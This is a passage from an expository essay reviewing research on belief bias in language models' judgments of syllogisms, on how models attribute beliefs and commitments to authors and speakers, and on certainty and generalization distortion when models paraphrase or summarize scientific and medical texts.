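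The competition had four subtasks. The first used plain syllogisms in English. The second added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the premises needed for the conclusion. The third and fourth repeated the first two in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

To calculate the content effect, the organizers sort the test items by validity and plausibility and find a system's accuracy in each of the four groups. Let VP be its accuracy, in percent, on valid arguments that are plausible, VI on valid but implausible ones, and IP and II the same for invalid arguments. Then

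content effect = ¼ (|VP − VI| + |IP − II| + |VP − IP| + |VI − II|)

The first two differences compare plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity. The last two compare valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and so measure a general lean towards one answer. The system's score is

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the subtasks with irrelevant premises, the average of accuracy and a measure of premise selection replaces accuracy.

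A system with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90. If its content effect is 10, its score drops to 90/(1 + ln 11), or about 26.5. An entry by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 96.34% accuracy and a content effect of only 2.15, but scored 44.86.

A single wrong answer lowers a perfect score of 100 to about 58. The English test set had 191 items, or about 48 per group, so one error lowers accuracy in its group by about 2 points. That group appears in two of the four differences, so the content effect rises to about 1. Two teams got one item wrong, which gave them 99.48% accuracy and a score of 57.68.

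Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone would produce. Imagine a system that is equally accurate in all four groups, with accuracy a (as a proportion) and N items per group. Random variation still makes the measured accuracies differ, and the expected content effect is roughly

200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For an unbiased system that is 98% accurate, with 48 items per group, the content effect expected from chance alone is about 2.3, which is enough to bring its score below half of a perfect score. In a comparison with simulated systems of this kind, only four of the real entries in the first subtask had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

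The formula also counts a bias towards one answer as a content effect. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a program that receives only an argument's logical structure, extracted by a language model. Its accuracy was 50.5% on valid believable arguments and 53.9% on valid unbelievable ones, against 98.0% and 97.2% on invalid ones. Believability hardly changed its accuracy, yet its average content effect was 26.28, nearly all of which came from its tendency to answer "invalid".

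The leaderboard extracts in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show how the leading teams did.

| Subtask | Leading scores |
|---|---|
| English | At least nine teams at 100 |
| English with irrelevant premises | Two teams at 100, the next at 99.47 |
| Twelve languages | Three teams at 100, the next at 82.59 |
| Twelve languages with irrelevant premises | One team at 97.18, the next at 49.51 |

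The scoring method exaggerates the difference between the teams in the last row. The second-placed system still judged validity correctly 90.1% of the time.

Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of model and prompt, using two Llama 4 models and Qwen3-32B, vote on each of the 960 training examples. The majority was right on 95.9% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 96.0% of those with unbelievable ones. So false premises did not make this group of models less accurate, at least in arguments of three sentences.

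### Why translating into symbols works

Several of the leading teams let the language model translate each argument into symbols and left the verdict to an ordinary program. Muhamad and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, replaces the three categories with letters and rewrites every sentence in one of four forms: "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B".
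2. A program finds the term that the two premises share and notes where it appears in each.
3. The program looks up the resulting pattern in a table. Of the 256 possible patterns, 24 are valid.

The competition's example about canines becomes "Some A are not B. No B are C. So all A are C." That pattern isn't in the table, so the program answers "invalid". Letters have already replaced the words "canine" and "mammal", so the truth of the conclusion can't influence the answer. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar table in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* and also scored 100 on the English subtask.

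Gemini 3 Flash was already 98.43% accurate when Muhamad and colleagues asked it for verdicts directly, but its content effect of 2.13 reduced its score to 45.74. The translation method raised accuracy by less than two points but more than doubled the score.

One of the supposed errors is also questionable. Gemini accepted the argument "No bikes are cars. Every bike is a vehicle. So some vehicles are bikes", and Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to plausibility bias. But the competition follows Aristotle in assuming that every category has members. On that assumption, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, so Gemini was right by the ordinary definition of validity. Kartáč and colleagues found the same pattern in an argument about birds. They explain that it counts as "invalid" because it breaks the rules for constructing a syllogism by mentioning birds in both premises and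 again in the conclusion.

Translating arguments into logical formulas helped a small model only when a separate program gave the verdict. Kartáč and colleagues tested the model, Qwen3 4B, on 500 English syllogisms. It was 84.2% accurate when it judged the arguments directly. Accuracy rose to 95.8% when it translated them into formulas and a theorem prover (a program that checks proofs) gave the verdict, but was only 79.2% when the model read the formulas and gave the verdict itself. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as labels, so they showed what the argument was about. The model may also just be bad at reading formulas.

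Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score, but without a prover or table. They fine-tuned a small text classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of which they generated by rule from the 256 patterns, some with meaningless symbols in place of nouns. The classifier scored 100 on the English subtask even without the extra training objectives they had designed to reduce bias. This fits the older finding that training on invented words helps.

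Prompting again gave mixed results. Li and colleagues, who also trained their model with placeholders instead of real nouns, report that prompting and structured chain of thought didn't help. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests, adding written-out reasoning to the worked examples raised the content effect of one Llama 4 model from 3.83 to 10.11, but that comparison used only 200 syllogisms, so chance could account for much of the increase.

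All the perfect systems benefit from the small number of argument patterns, because a team can list or train on every one. That is impossible for the arguments in an essay. Translation also becomes harder in ordinary prose. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, a logic program settled the vote when the models split three to two, and it overruled a correct majority 11 times, each time by rejecting a valid argument. In one case, this was probably because the language model mistranslated the sentence "Under no circumstances is a flower a tree". Such mistakes usually break the link between premises and conclusion, so they make valid arguments look invalid and seldom do the reverse.

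The competition shows that a system can judge validity almost perfectly once a program has removed an argument's content. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can reason correctly with the content in view. A summary has to keep the content, since readers want to know what the author said about wages and poverty.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias in the models' internal states. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents a property such as validity in a simple way, the arguments it judges valid should lie in a different part of that space from those it judges invalid, with a consistent direction from one group to the other.

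They found and compared these directions as follows:

1. They gave a model syllogisms to judge and recorded its activations at the last token before its answer. They averaged the activations for the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the validity direction.
2. They gave the model single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", and asked whether each was true. The average for "true" minus the average for "false" is the plausibility direction.
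3. They measured how closely the two directions align using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
4. They added one direction to the model's activations while it was doing the other task, or subtracted it, always pushing against the model's original answer. Then they counted how many answers changed.

In the first two steps, they sorted the examples by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. The directions therefore reflect what the model treats as valid or true, including its mistakes.

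Each direction could steer the model's judgments on its own task. Adding or subtracting the validity direction changed nearly every validity verdict in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B and almost none in the early layers. The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the layers where steering worked. As a control, the researchers found directions for two unrelated tasks, judging whether a request was harmful and whether one category included another. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

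The last test is the most informative, because two directions could be similar without either affecting the other task. In some late layers, the plausibility direction changed most validity verdicts, and the validity direction changed most truth judgements. So an internal signal that normally goes with "this statement is true" can make a model call an argument valid.

A sceptic could reply that steering works only near the output, where the model is about to produce "valid" or "true". These words are close in everyday English (people call a true point "valid"), so the directions might be similar because the answers are. The controls show that not every pair of yes-or-no tasks gives similar directions, but they don't rule out this explanation, because "harmless" is much further in meaning from "valid" than "true" is.

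Models tend to show more bias when the two directions are more similar. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect. The content effect here includes only differences between plausible and implausible arguments, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" doesn't inflate it. Answering at once instead of reasoning first added about 19 points, as much as the difference associated with an increase of about 0.33 in similarity. Chain of thought reduced the bias without making the two directions significantly less similar, so it doesn't seem to work by separating validity from plausibility at the last step.

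Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity problems, subtracted the average over all the plausibility problems, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2. Accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors as before, but they depended less on belief. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. It reports the same accuracy for that model with chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be an error.

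They don't know why models mix up the two properties, but they suggest the training data are responsible. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so a model is trained on few valid arguments with false premises. If that is right, the training data contain too few examples of the reasoning used in a reductio or a thought experiment. Nobody has counted how often such arguments occur in training data.

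Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) looked for the individual components that do the reasoning. They traced a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out a task. Many of these are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. As Akinfaderin and Diallo describe it, the circuit works in three stages, which include suppressing the middle term (the one that links the premises but is absent from the conclusion) and passing on the remaining information through "mover heads". Other attention heads, which encode knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit. On this account, a model has a mechanism for reasoning about form, but its beliefs also affect the result.

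That is more hopeful than if models only imitated the look of a valid argument, because it leaves something to repair. Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to repair it with activation steering. Bertolazzi and colleagues explain that this method compares activations that led to correct answers with activations that led to belief-biased ones, and steers the model towards the former. It requires examples with known answers, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues' own method needs only the two tasks. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) extended work on steering to syllogisms in more than one language, and they present their findings as a step towards models that reason reliably across languages. All these methods require access to a model's internal states, so people who use a commercial model through its website can't apply them.

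### The same verdict, whoever holds the premises

A syllogism in a test has no author arguing for it. The researcher supplies two premises and asks what follows, and nothing in the problem indicates that anyone believes the premises.

Four economists might use the argument "Any rise that costs no jobs cuts poverty. This rise costs no jobs. So this rise cuts poverty" in different ways. One might assert all three sentences, another might suppose the second to see where it leads, a third might attribute the first to Smith, and a fourth might grant both premises to attack the conclusion. The argument is valid in all four cases, so a model that answers "valid" each time gets full marks even if it can't distinguish these four uses.

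Low scores are more informative. If a model rejects this argument because it has learned that rises reduce employment, it will probably misreport what the second economist derived from the supposition. But it might still correctly report that the economist only supposed the premise. Even the subtasks with irrelevant premises don't test whether a model can distinguish supposing a premise from believing it, because they require a system to choose the premises that the conclusion needs, and those can include premises the author doesn't believe.

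The studies of models' internal states have the same gap. Bertolazzi and colleagues found directions representing "this follows" and "this is true", but didn't look for one representing "the author asserts this".

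## Identifying who is committed to a claim

Linguists use a three-step task to test whether a human or machine reader can tell who in a text holds which claim. The reader finds each event a sentence mentions, identifies the people or organizations that take a stance on it, and labels each stance. An event is anything the text presents as happening or being the case, such as a sale, a remark or a fall in prices.

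*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The sentence mentions two events, the saying and the phasing out, and has two sources, the sentence's author and Trurit Inc.

| Event | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| said | the author | true |
| phasing | the author | unknown |
| phasing | Trurit Inc. | true |

The author vouches that Trurit Inc. made the claim, but not that the claim is true. The company is a nested source, meaning a person or organization in the text to whom the author attributes a claim. Labelling the phasing out "true" for the author would be an endorsement error. The correct label, "unknown", describes only what the sentence commits the author to, and the author may privately be quite sure about the routers.

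The labels come from FactBank, a collection of annotated sentences that Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009. Besides "true", "false" and "unknown", it has labels for "probably true" and "probably false". It also allows for nested sources, as when a spokesperson reports what officials said. Most later collections record only the author's commitments. CommitmentBank (2019), for example, contains real passages where a clause follows a verb such as "think" or "know" inside a question, a negation, an "if" clause or the scope of a word like "might". People rated how committed each passage's author is to that clause.

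### Why the scores for nested sources are so low

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 280 FactBank sentences, using two designs. In the unified design, they used one prompt to get the events, sources and labels from the language model. In the hybrid design, a small model trained on FactBank marked the events, and the language model provided the sources and labels.

They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both wrong answers and missing ones:

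F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + spurious + missing)

The table gives F1 in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Author, unified | Author, hybrid | Nested, unified | Nested, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 22.9 |

The best score for the author's commitments, 78.9%, slightly beat the previous record of 76.6%, set by a model trained on FactBank itself. The best score for nested sources was only 25.3%, but because of how the task was scored, this doesn't show that models misread three out of four reported claims.

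An answer counts only if its source, event and label all match the annotators' exactly. FactBank names each source by a single word, so the correct source for the routers is "Inc.". Where a sentence calls the company "it", the correct source can be "it", and a model that gives the company's name instead gets no credit. Murzaku and Rambow therefore had GPT-4o convert the models' source names into FactBank's style. That step alone raised R1's nested score from 17.5% to 25.3%, with no change in how well R1 had understood the sentences.

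The scorer also counts a near miss as two errors, a spurious answer and a missing one. Suppose the annotators mark four nested claims, and a model finds all four events and stances but names two of the sources differently. The model then has two correct answers, two spurious ones and two missing ones, for an F1 of 50%.

Murzaku and Rambow sorted R1's mistakes on nested sources in the hybrid design:

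- 123 wrong sources
- 77 missed events
- 73 spurious events
- 53 wrong labels

(The paper's appendix swaps the last two figures.) Of the 326 mistakes, 150 concern what counts as an event, which is hard to decide for nouns such as "acquisition" or "construction". Every attribution in a summary could be correct even if that question were left unsettled.

The wrong labels include both misreadings and defensible answers. The two most common errors were "true" and "probably true" where the annotators had put "unknown". In "Mary offered to buy an apple", marking the buying as true is a misreading, since Mary may never have bought one. But FactBank also uses "unknown" for Mary's stance in "Mary said it will happen", because the event lies in the future. Most readers would say that Mary expects it to happen, and it would be accurate to summarize the sentence that way.

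Still, I don't think the conventions explain the whole gap.

The author scores depend on the same lists of events and much the same labels as the nested scores, and R1's author score was 77.6%. When Murzaku and Rambow converted R1's source names to match the annotators', its nested score rose only to 27.1%. Models of that generation seem to have been worse at linking claims to nested sources than at labelling the author's commitments, though exact matching can't measure how much worse.

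The paper is unclear about which way the model gets the source wrong, and this matters most for endorsement errors. The text describes the most common mistake as naming the author instead of the nested source, which attributes someone else's view to the author. But the appendix lists 50 source mistakes under "Gold=AUTHOR", which would normally mean that the author was the right answer and the model named someone else. A summary with this second mistake would attribute the author's own claims to someone else.

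The author score doesn't settle the question either, because it combines events that authors plainly assert with events they only report. A model could score well while still treating authors as committed to many of the claims they only report.

### Beliefs that the model can tell are false

Questions in KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) avoid these scoring problems because they concern one claim and one believer. A typical question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is "yes", whether or not X is true.

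Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Machine Intelligence, November 2025). GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones.

R1's score is too low to be explained by simple confusion about who believes what. A model guessing among three options would be right about a third of the time. R1 was right less than half that often, so it was probably answering some other question consistently, such as whether X is true.

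Models were much better at acknowledging false beliefs when the believer was someone other than the user. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, but their accuracy fell by only 1.6% for beliefs of the form "Mary believes that X". For older models, the falls were 38.6% and 15.5%. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 15 models, reports the same pattern for individual models. On false beliefs, GPT-4o scored 64.4% in the first person and 87% in the third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69% and 97%.

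The author of an essay is a third person to the model that summarizes it, so the third-person results are the better guide here. They are far less alarming than the headline figures. However, the third-person tests are easier than identifying what an essay's author endorses, because "Mary believes that X" states who believes what, but the reader of an argument has to work that out.

KaBLE's main finding also concerns the mistake of denying that people hold a belief they have just stated. This differs from an endorsement error, which is attributing to people a belief they haven't stated, and a model could be prone to either mistake without the other.

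### Does correcting a belief mean losing track of it?

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the research, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains. When he asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT doesn't acknowledge his belief and replies that the idea is a myth. But a model can hardly correct a belief without registering that someone has expressed it. An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain said that models confuse attributing beliefs with verifying facts. If that is right, telling a model which of the two to do should remove most of the errors.

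Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models on KaBLE's first-person questions, adding an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Instruction | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
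| Must check facts | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Must not check facts | 94.5% | 80.7% |

All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so a reminder of the topic can't explain the jump to 80.7%. Some models changed almost completely, such as Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which went from 33% to 96% on false claims with "believe".

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In one case, the user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B took the question to be whether this was true, corrected the names of the pope and the religion, and answered "no". Nguyen and Salim used a language model to classify 9,000 pieces of reasoning. In about 43% of them, the model had checked the facts. When the claim was false, the answers that followed a fact check were right 25.1% of the time, compared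 with 75.8% for the rest.

After "I seriously doubt that X", models did about 14 points better when X was false. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, since a model that classifies X as false will also classify it as doubtful.

Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models to reduce attention from each answer to the words of the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention had little or no effect in the other nine models, so the instruction provides much stronger evidence.

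The objection is therefore largely right about these models, though they still missed about one false belief in five when told not to check facts. But this doesn't show that they can tell who is committed to which claims in an essay. The question repeats the user's statement almost word for word and the right answer is always "yes", so a model can answer correctly by matching the two sentences. The questions also don't include anyone else, such as Smith or an imaginary objector, whose views a model could confuse with the user's. Nor do the "suppose" questions test suppositions made for the sake of argument, because "I suppose that X" expresses a tentative belief, and nobody goes on to reason from X.

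The default behaviour still matters, because few people who ask for a summary tell the model not to check the facts. A model that checks facts by default might correct an author's supposition when it should report it.

### What "know", "if" and "might" do to a claim

Outside KaBLE's short questions, readers have to work out from grammar who is committed to a claim. Factive verbs, such as "know", "realize" and "point out", normally commit the speaker to the clause that follows, even when the verb is negated or comes after "if".

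| Sentence | Does the author accept that poverty fell? |
|---|---|
| Smith knows that poverty fell. | Yes |
| Smith doesn't know that poverty fell. | Usually |
| If Smith knows that poverty fell, she will say so. | Usually |
| Smith believes that poverty fell. | Not stated |
| If poverty fell, Smith was right. | Not stated |
| Poverty might have fallen. | Only as a possibility |
| Smith thinks she knows that poverty fell. | Not stated |

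"Usually" is needed because an author can write "Smith doesn't know that poverty fell, because it didn't," which denies that poverty fell. In the last row, "knows" is inside a report of what Smith thinks, so it doesn't commit the author to the claim. Jiang and de Marneffe's 2021 paper on BERT, an early language model, has a sentence of that kind as its title, *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*. They concluded that BERT failed where commitment depended on context.

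Later models were not reliable on factive verbs either. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the models in their study had no firm grasp of the rule that people can know only what is true. A model that doesn't apply this rule might read "Smith knows that poverty fell" as a report of Smith's opinion and miss that the author also accepts that poverty fell. This mistake is the opposite of an endorsement error and misstates the author's position just as badly.

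A conditional can also commit the speaker to something that doesn't depend on the "if". Someone who says "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" leaves open whether Theo hates sonnets, but listeners conclude that he has a wife. Some theories of meaning predict only that he has a wife if he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, and *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) examines it in language models. A faithful summary of a conditional argument like this one has to preserve the speaker's commitment to Theo having a wife without attributing to the speaker the claim that he hates sonnets.

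There is less evidence on modals such as "might". Murzaku and Rambow's instructions to their models gave "might", "could" and "likely" the same label, "probably true". But writing that a wage rise might cut poverty is a much weaker claim than writing that it is likely to, so a model could follow those instructions perfectly and still overstate an author's commitment to a hedged claim.

### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

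A study of newer models directly tests whether they respond to a sentence's force, such as whether it is asserted or only supposed, as well as its content. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. There is no clash if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud or supposing it.

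In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, a woman called Robin says this sincerely. In another, a teacher has asked her to read the first part from a worksheet and add a comment. The models judged whether her statement made sense.

| Sentence | Rise in acceptance on the worksheet version, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
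|---|---|---|
| The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. | 53 points | 40 points |
| The side gate is closed, but that's okay. | 6 points | 15 points |
| It's my turn, but I don't believe that. | −4 points | 10 points |

The classroom setting alone had little effect. Acceptance rose sharply only when Robin disowned words she was reading aloud, so most of the models distinguished reading a claim from asserting it.

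Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models got there by thinking about Robin. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they recognized a famous puzzle and applied its known solution. To look further, the researchers used a standard model of communication in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

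Here S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation s says sentence u, P(s) is the probability of the situation before the listener hears the sentence, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener assigns to the situation after hearing it. The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. Separately, they asked how likely each situation was, given the sentence. They reduced both sets of ratings to "possible" or "not possible" and compared them.

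The models' answers were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has good evidence that the side gate is closed but still believes it is open. Most of the models ruled out her saying "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" in this situation. But when they started from the sentence, they accepted the same situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning switched on, models accepted an average of 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out for the speaker, depending on the model family.

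That is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because the formula depends on relative probabilities. If Robin would say the odd sentence once in a hundred times in this situation and once in ten thousand in any other, a listener who hears it should strongly favour this situation. Reducing the ratings to "possible" and "not possible" can hide that difference. The mentions of Moore are a better reason for caution, since a model that reads "suppose a minimum wage rise eliminates no jobs" has no famous puzzle to recognize.

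### What the writer of an assigned text really thinks

All these tests leave out writers who argue for a position because somebody asked them to. Jones and Harris found that people assume such writers hold the views they were told to defend. A model that made the same error would mistake a debating exercise or a devil's advocate's brief for a statement of the writer's beliefs.

The closest test of language models is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which looked for 30 biases in 20 models. It cites the Jones and Harris experiment as background to its test of attribution errors, but that test measures whether a model judges behaviour differently in the role of the person acting than in the role of an observer. A model could judge behaviour the same way in both roles and still take every essay written for an assigned position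 as sincere. More recent work by Bobo Li and colleagues, cited in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), also deals with actors and observers.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) studied how writing an essay affects a model's own stated attitude. After GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, its stated attitude towards him moved in the direction of the essay. It moved much further when the prompt gave the model an apparent choice of side. This resembles the way people adjust their attitudes to match what they have done, but it is not evidence of what GPT-4o would conclude about another writer.

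Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would give a model an essay and the instruction that produced it, then ask what the writer believes. The test would be inexpensive to run. The model would need the option to answer that it can't tell, because of the objection critics raised to the human experiments. The essays would also have to be new and the set-up unfamiliar, because a model that can name Moore would probably also recognize an exam answer about Castro's Cuba.

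## Summarizing and paraphrasing without changing a claim's status

A model that can say who holds a claim when asked may still leave this out of a summary, where nobody asks. Summaries have to be short, and the words that mark a claim's status are easy to cut. In the minimum wage passage, they are "suppose", "Smith holds that", "then" and "if Smith is right", or nine words out of 38. Without them, the first three sentences read:

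> A minimum wage rise costs no jobs. The rise would cut poverty. The rise pays for itself.

All three sentences are still grammatical without "suppose", even though the author endorses none of them. Cutting a noun or a main verb would usually leave a visible gap. The rejection comes in a separate sentence, "But the first step fails", which makes little sense without the supposition. A summary of a longer essay could easily drop both "suppose" and the rejection.

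Such losses are hard to check for because an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). The summary may lose a condition needed to preserve the meaning even though the source supports every statement that remains. Most research has therefore looked at changes that are easier to see, such as changes in how certain a claim sounds or how widely it applies.

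### Does a paraphrase stay as certain as the original?

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied rewriting that should preserve meaning. Let c be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change made by a rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers don't measure c directly. Instead, an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) compares the two texts:

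1. GPT-5.4 mini sees the texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the original, and reasons about the certainty of each.
2. It says which text is more certain on a five-point scale, with "no clear difference" in the middle.
3. It does this again with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text, the milder one counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

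To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 pairs on the same scale. They often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it is reasonable to use the judge to compare models. But even a slight shift counts as distortion, so a rate of 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the rewrites would mislead a reader.

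The scientific texts were 397 single-sentence findings, which models either paraphrased or rewrote for *The New York Times*. The medical texts were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half chosen because they contained a marker such as "suggests". Models paraphrased these or simplified them for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed certainty and each model's ratio of increases to decreases.

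| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Medical, paraphrase | Medical, simplified | Raised ÷ lowered, science | Raised ÷ lowered, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
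| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The paper reports that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Its table is a little more mixed, since two models were about even on the scientific texts and Llama usually lowered certainty on the medical ones. Tentative sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, but this doesn't explain the whole pattern. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the most tentative texts and lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most confident.

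In the news task, Claude and Gemini used phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have", and stronger verbs, such as "discovered". "Discovered" expresses more certainty and, like "pointed out", commits the writer as well as the scientists to the claim. A rewrite that turns "our results suggest" into "researchers discovered" keeps the attribution but adds an endorsement that is not in the source.

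Journalists also do this. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies that found inflation in around 30% of scientific findings passed on through the media. Their own judge detected a change in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the findings, against 44% to 75% for the models. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because journalists had other aims and more context. The 30% figure counts only increases, while the 23.9% figure counts changes in both directions.

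Larger models were sometimes somewhat better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version, but raised it in only 15.1%. It must therefore have lowered certainty in about 31%, twice as often as it raised it, so the general tendency to inflate certainty doesn't hold for GPT-5.4 on news rewrites.

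### Repeated paraphrasing, decoding and instructions

People often summarize texts that are already summaries, so small changes might add up. To test this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, but the change in the X-ray reports kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed.

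If each round had raised 20% of the still-unchanged sentences, the total after five rounds would have been about 67%. So later rounds raised a smaller share than the first, but they seldom reversed earlier changes. This makes sense, because once a "may" is removed, the next input contains no trace of it. The X-ray reports also had more markers of uncertainty that could be lost, with 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings.

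In the main experiments, models chose each word with some randomness. This randomness did not cause the distortion, which rose by 9% to 20% when the researchers switched to greedy decoding (always picking the most likely next word). Most of the increase came from added certainty.

Instructions helped only partly. The researchers told models to keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported and leave the level of certainty alone. With all three instructions, average distortion on scientific texts fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. That is an improvement on average, but a single summary is still wrong about 40% of the time by this measure.

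The models' own opinions don't seem to explain why they change a claim's certainty. Belem and colleagues asked models how strongly they believed each scientific claim and found no meaningful link between that belief and whether the models made the claim sound more or less certain. With syllogisms, by contrast, believability does affect models' verdicts. Models may be copying the conventions of a genre, such as science news, or training on human preferences may reward answers that sound decisive, but the study doesn't test either explanation.

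In a further experiment, closer to ordinary summarizing, models summarized or paraphrased 500 whole academic abstracts, and the judge first matched each finding to its counterpart in the output. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. The researchers have checked this version of the judge only on rewrites with planted changes, and they treat the results as preliminary.

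### From the people in a study to people in general

A summary can keep every "may" and still claim too much by applying a result to more people than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Coders marked a text as "generalized" if any of its claims about results was one of the following:

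- a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "many" or "75%", like "parental warmth is protective"
- any other claim in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained generalized claims. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was for four models' summaries.

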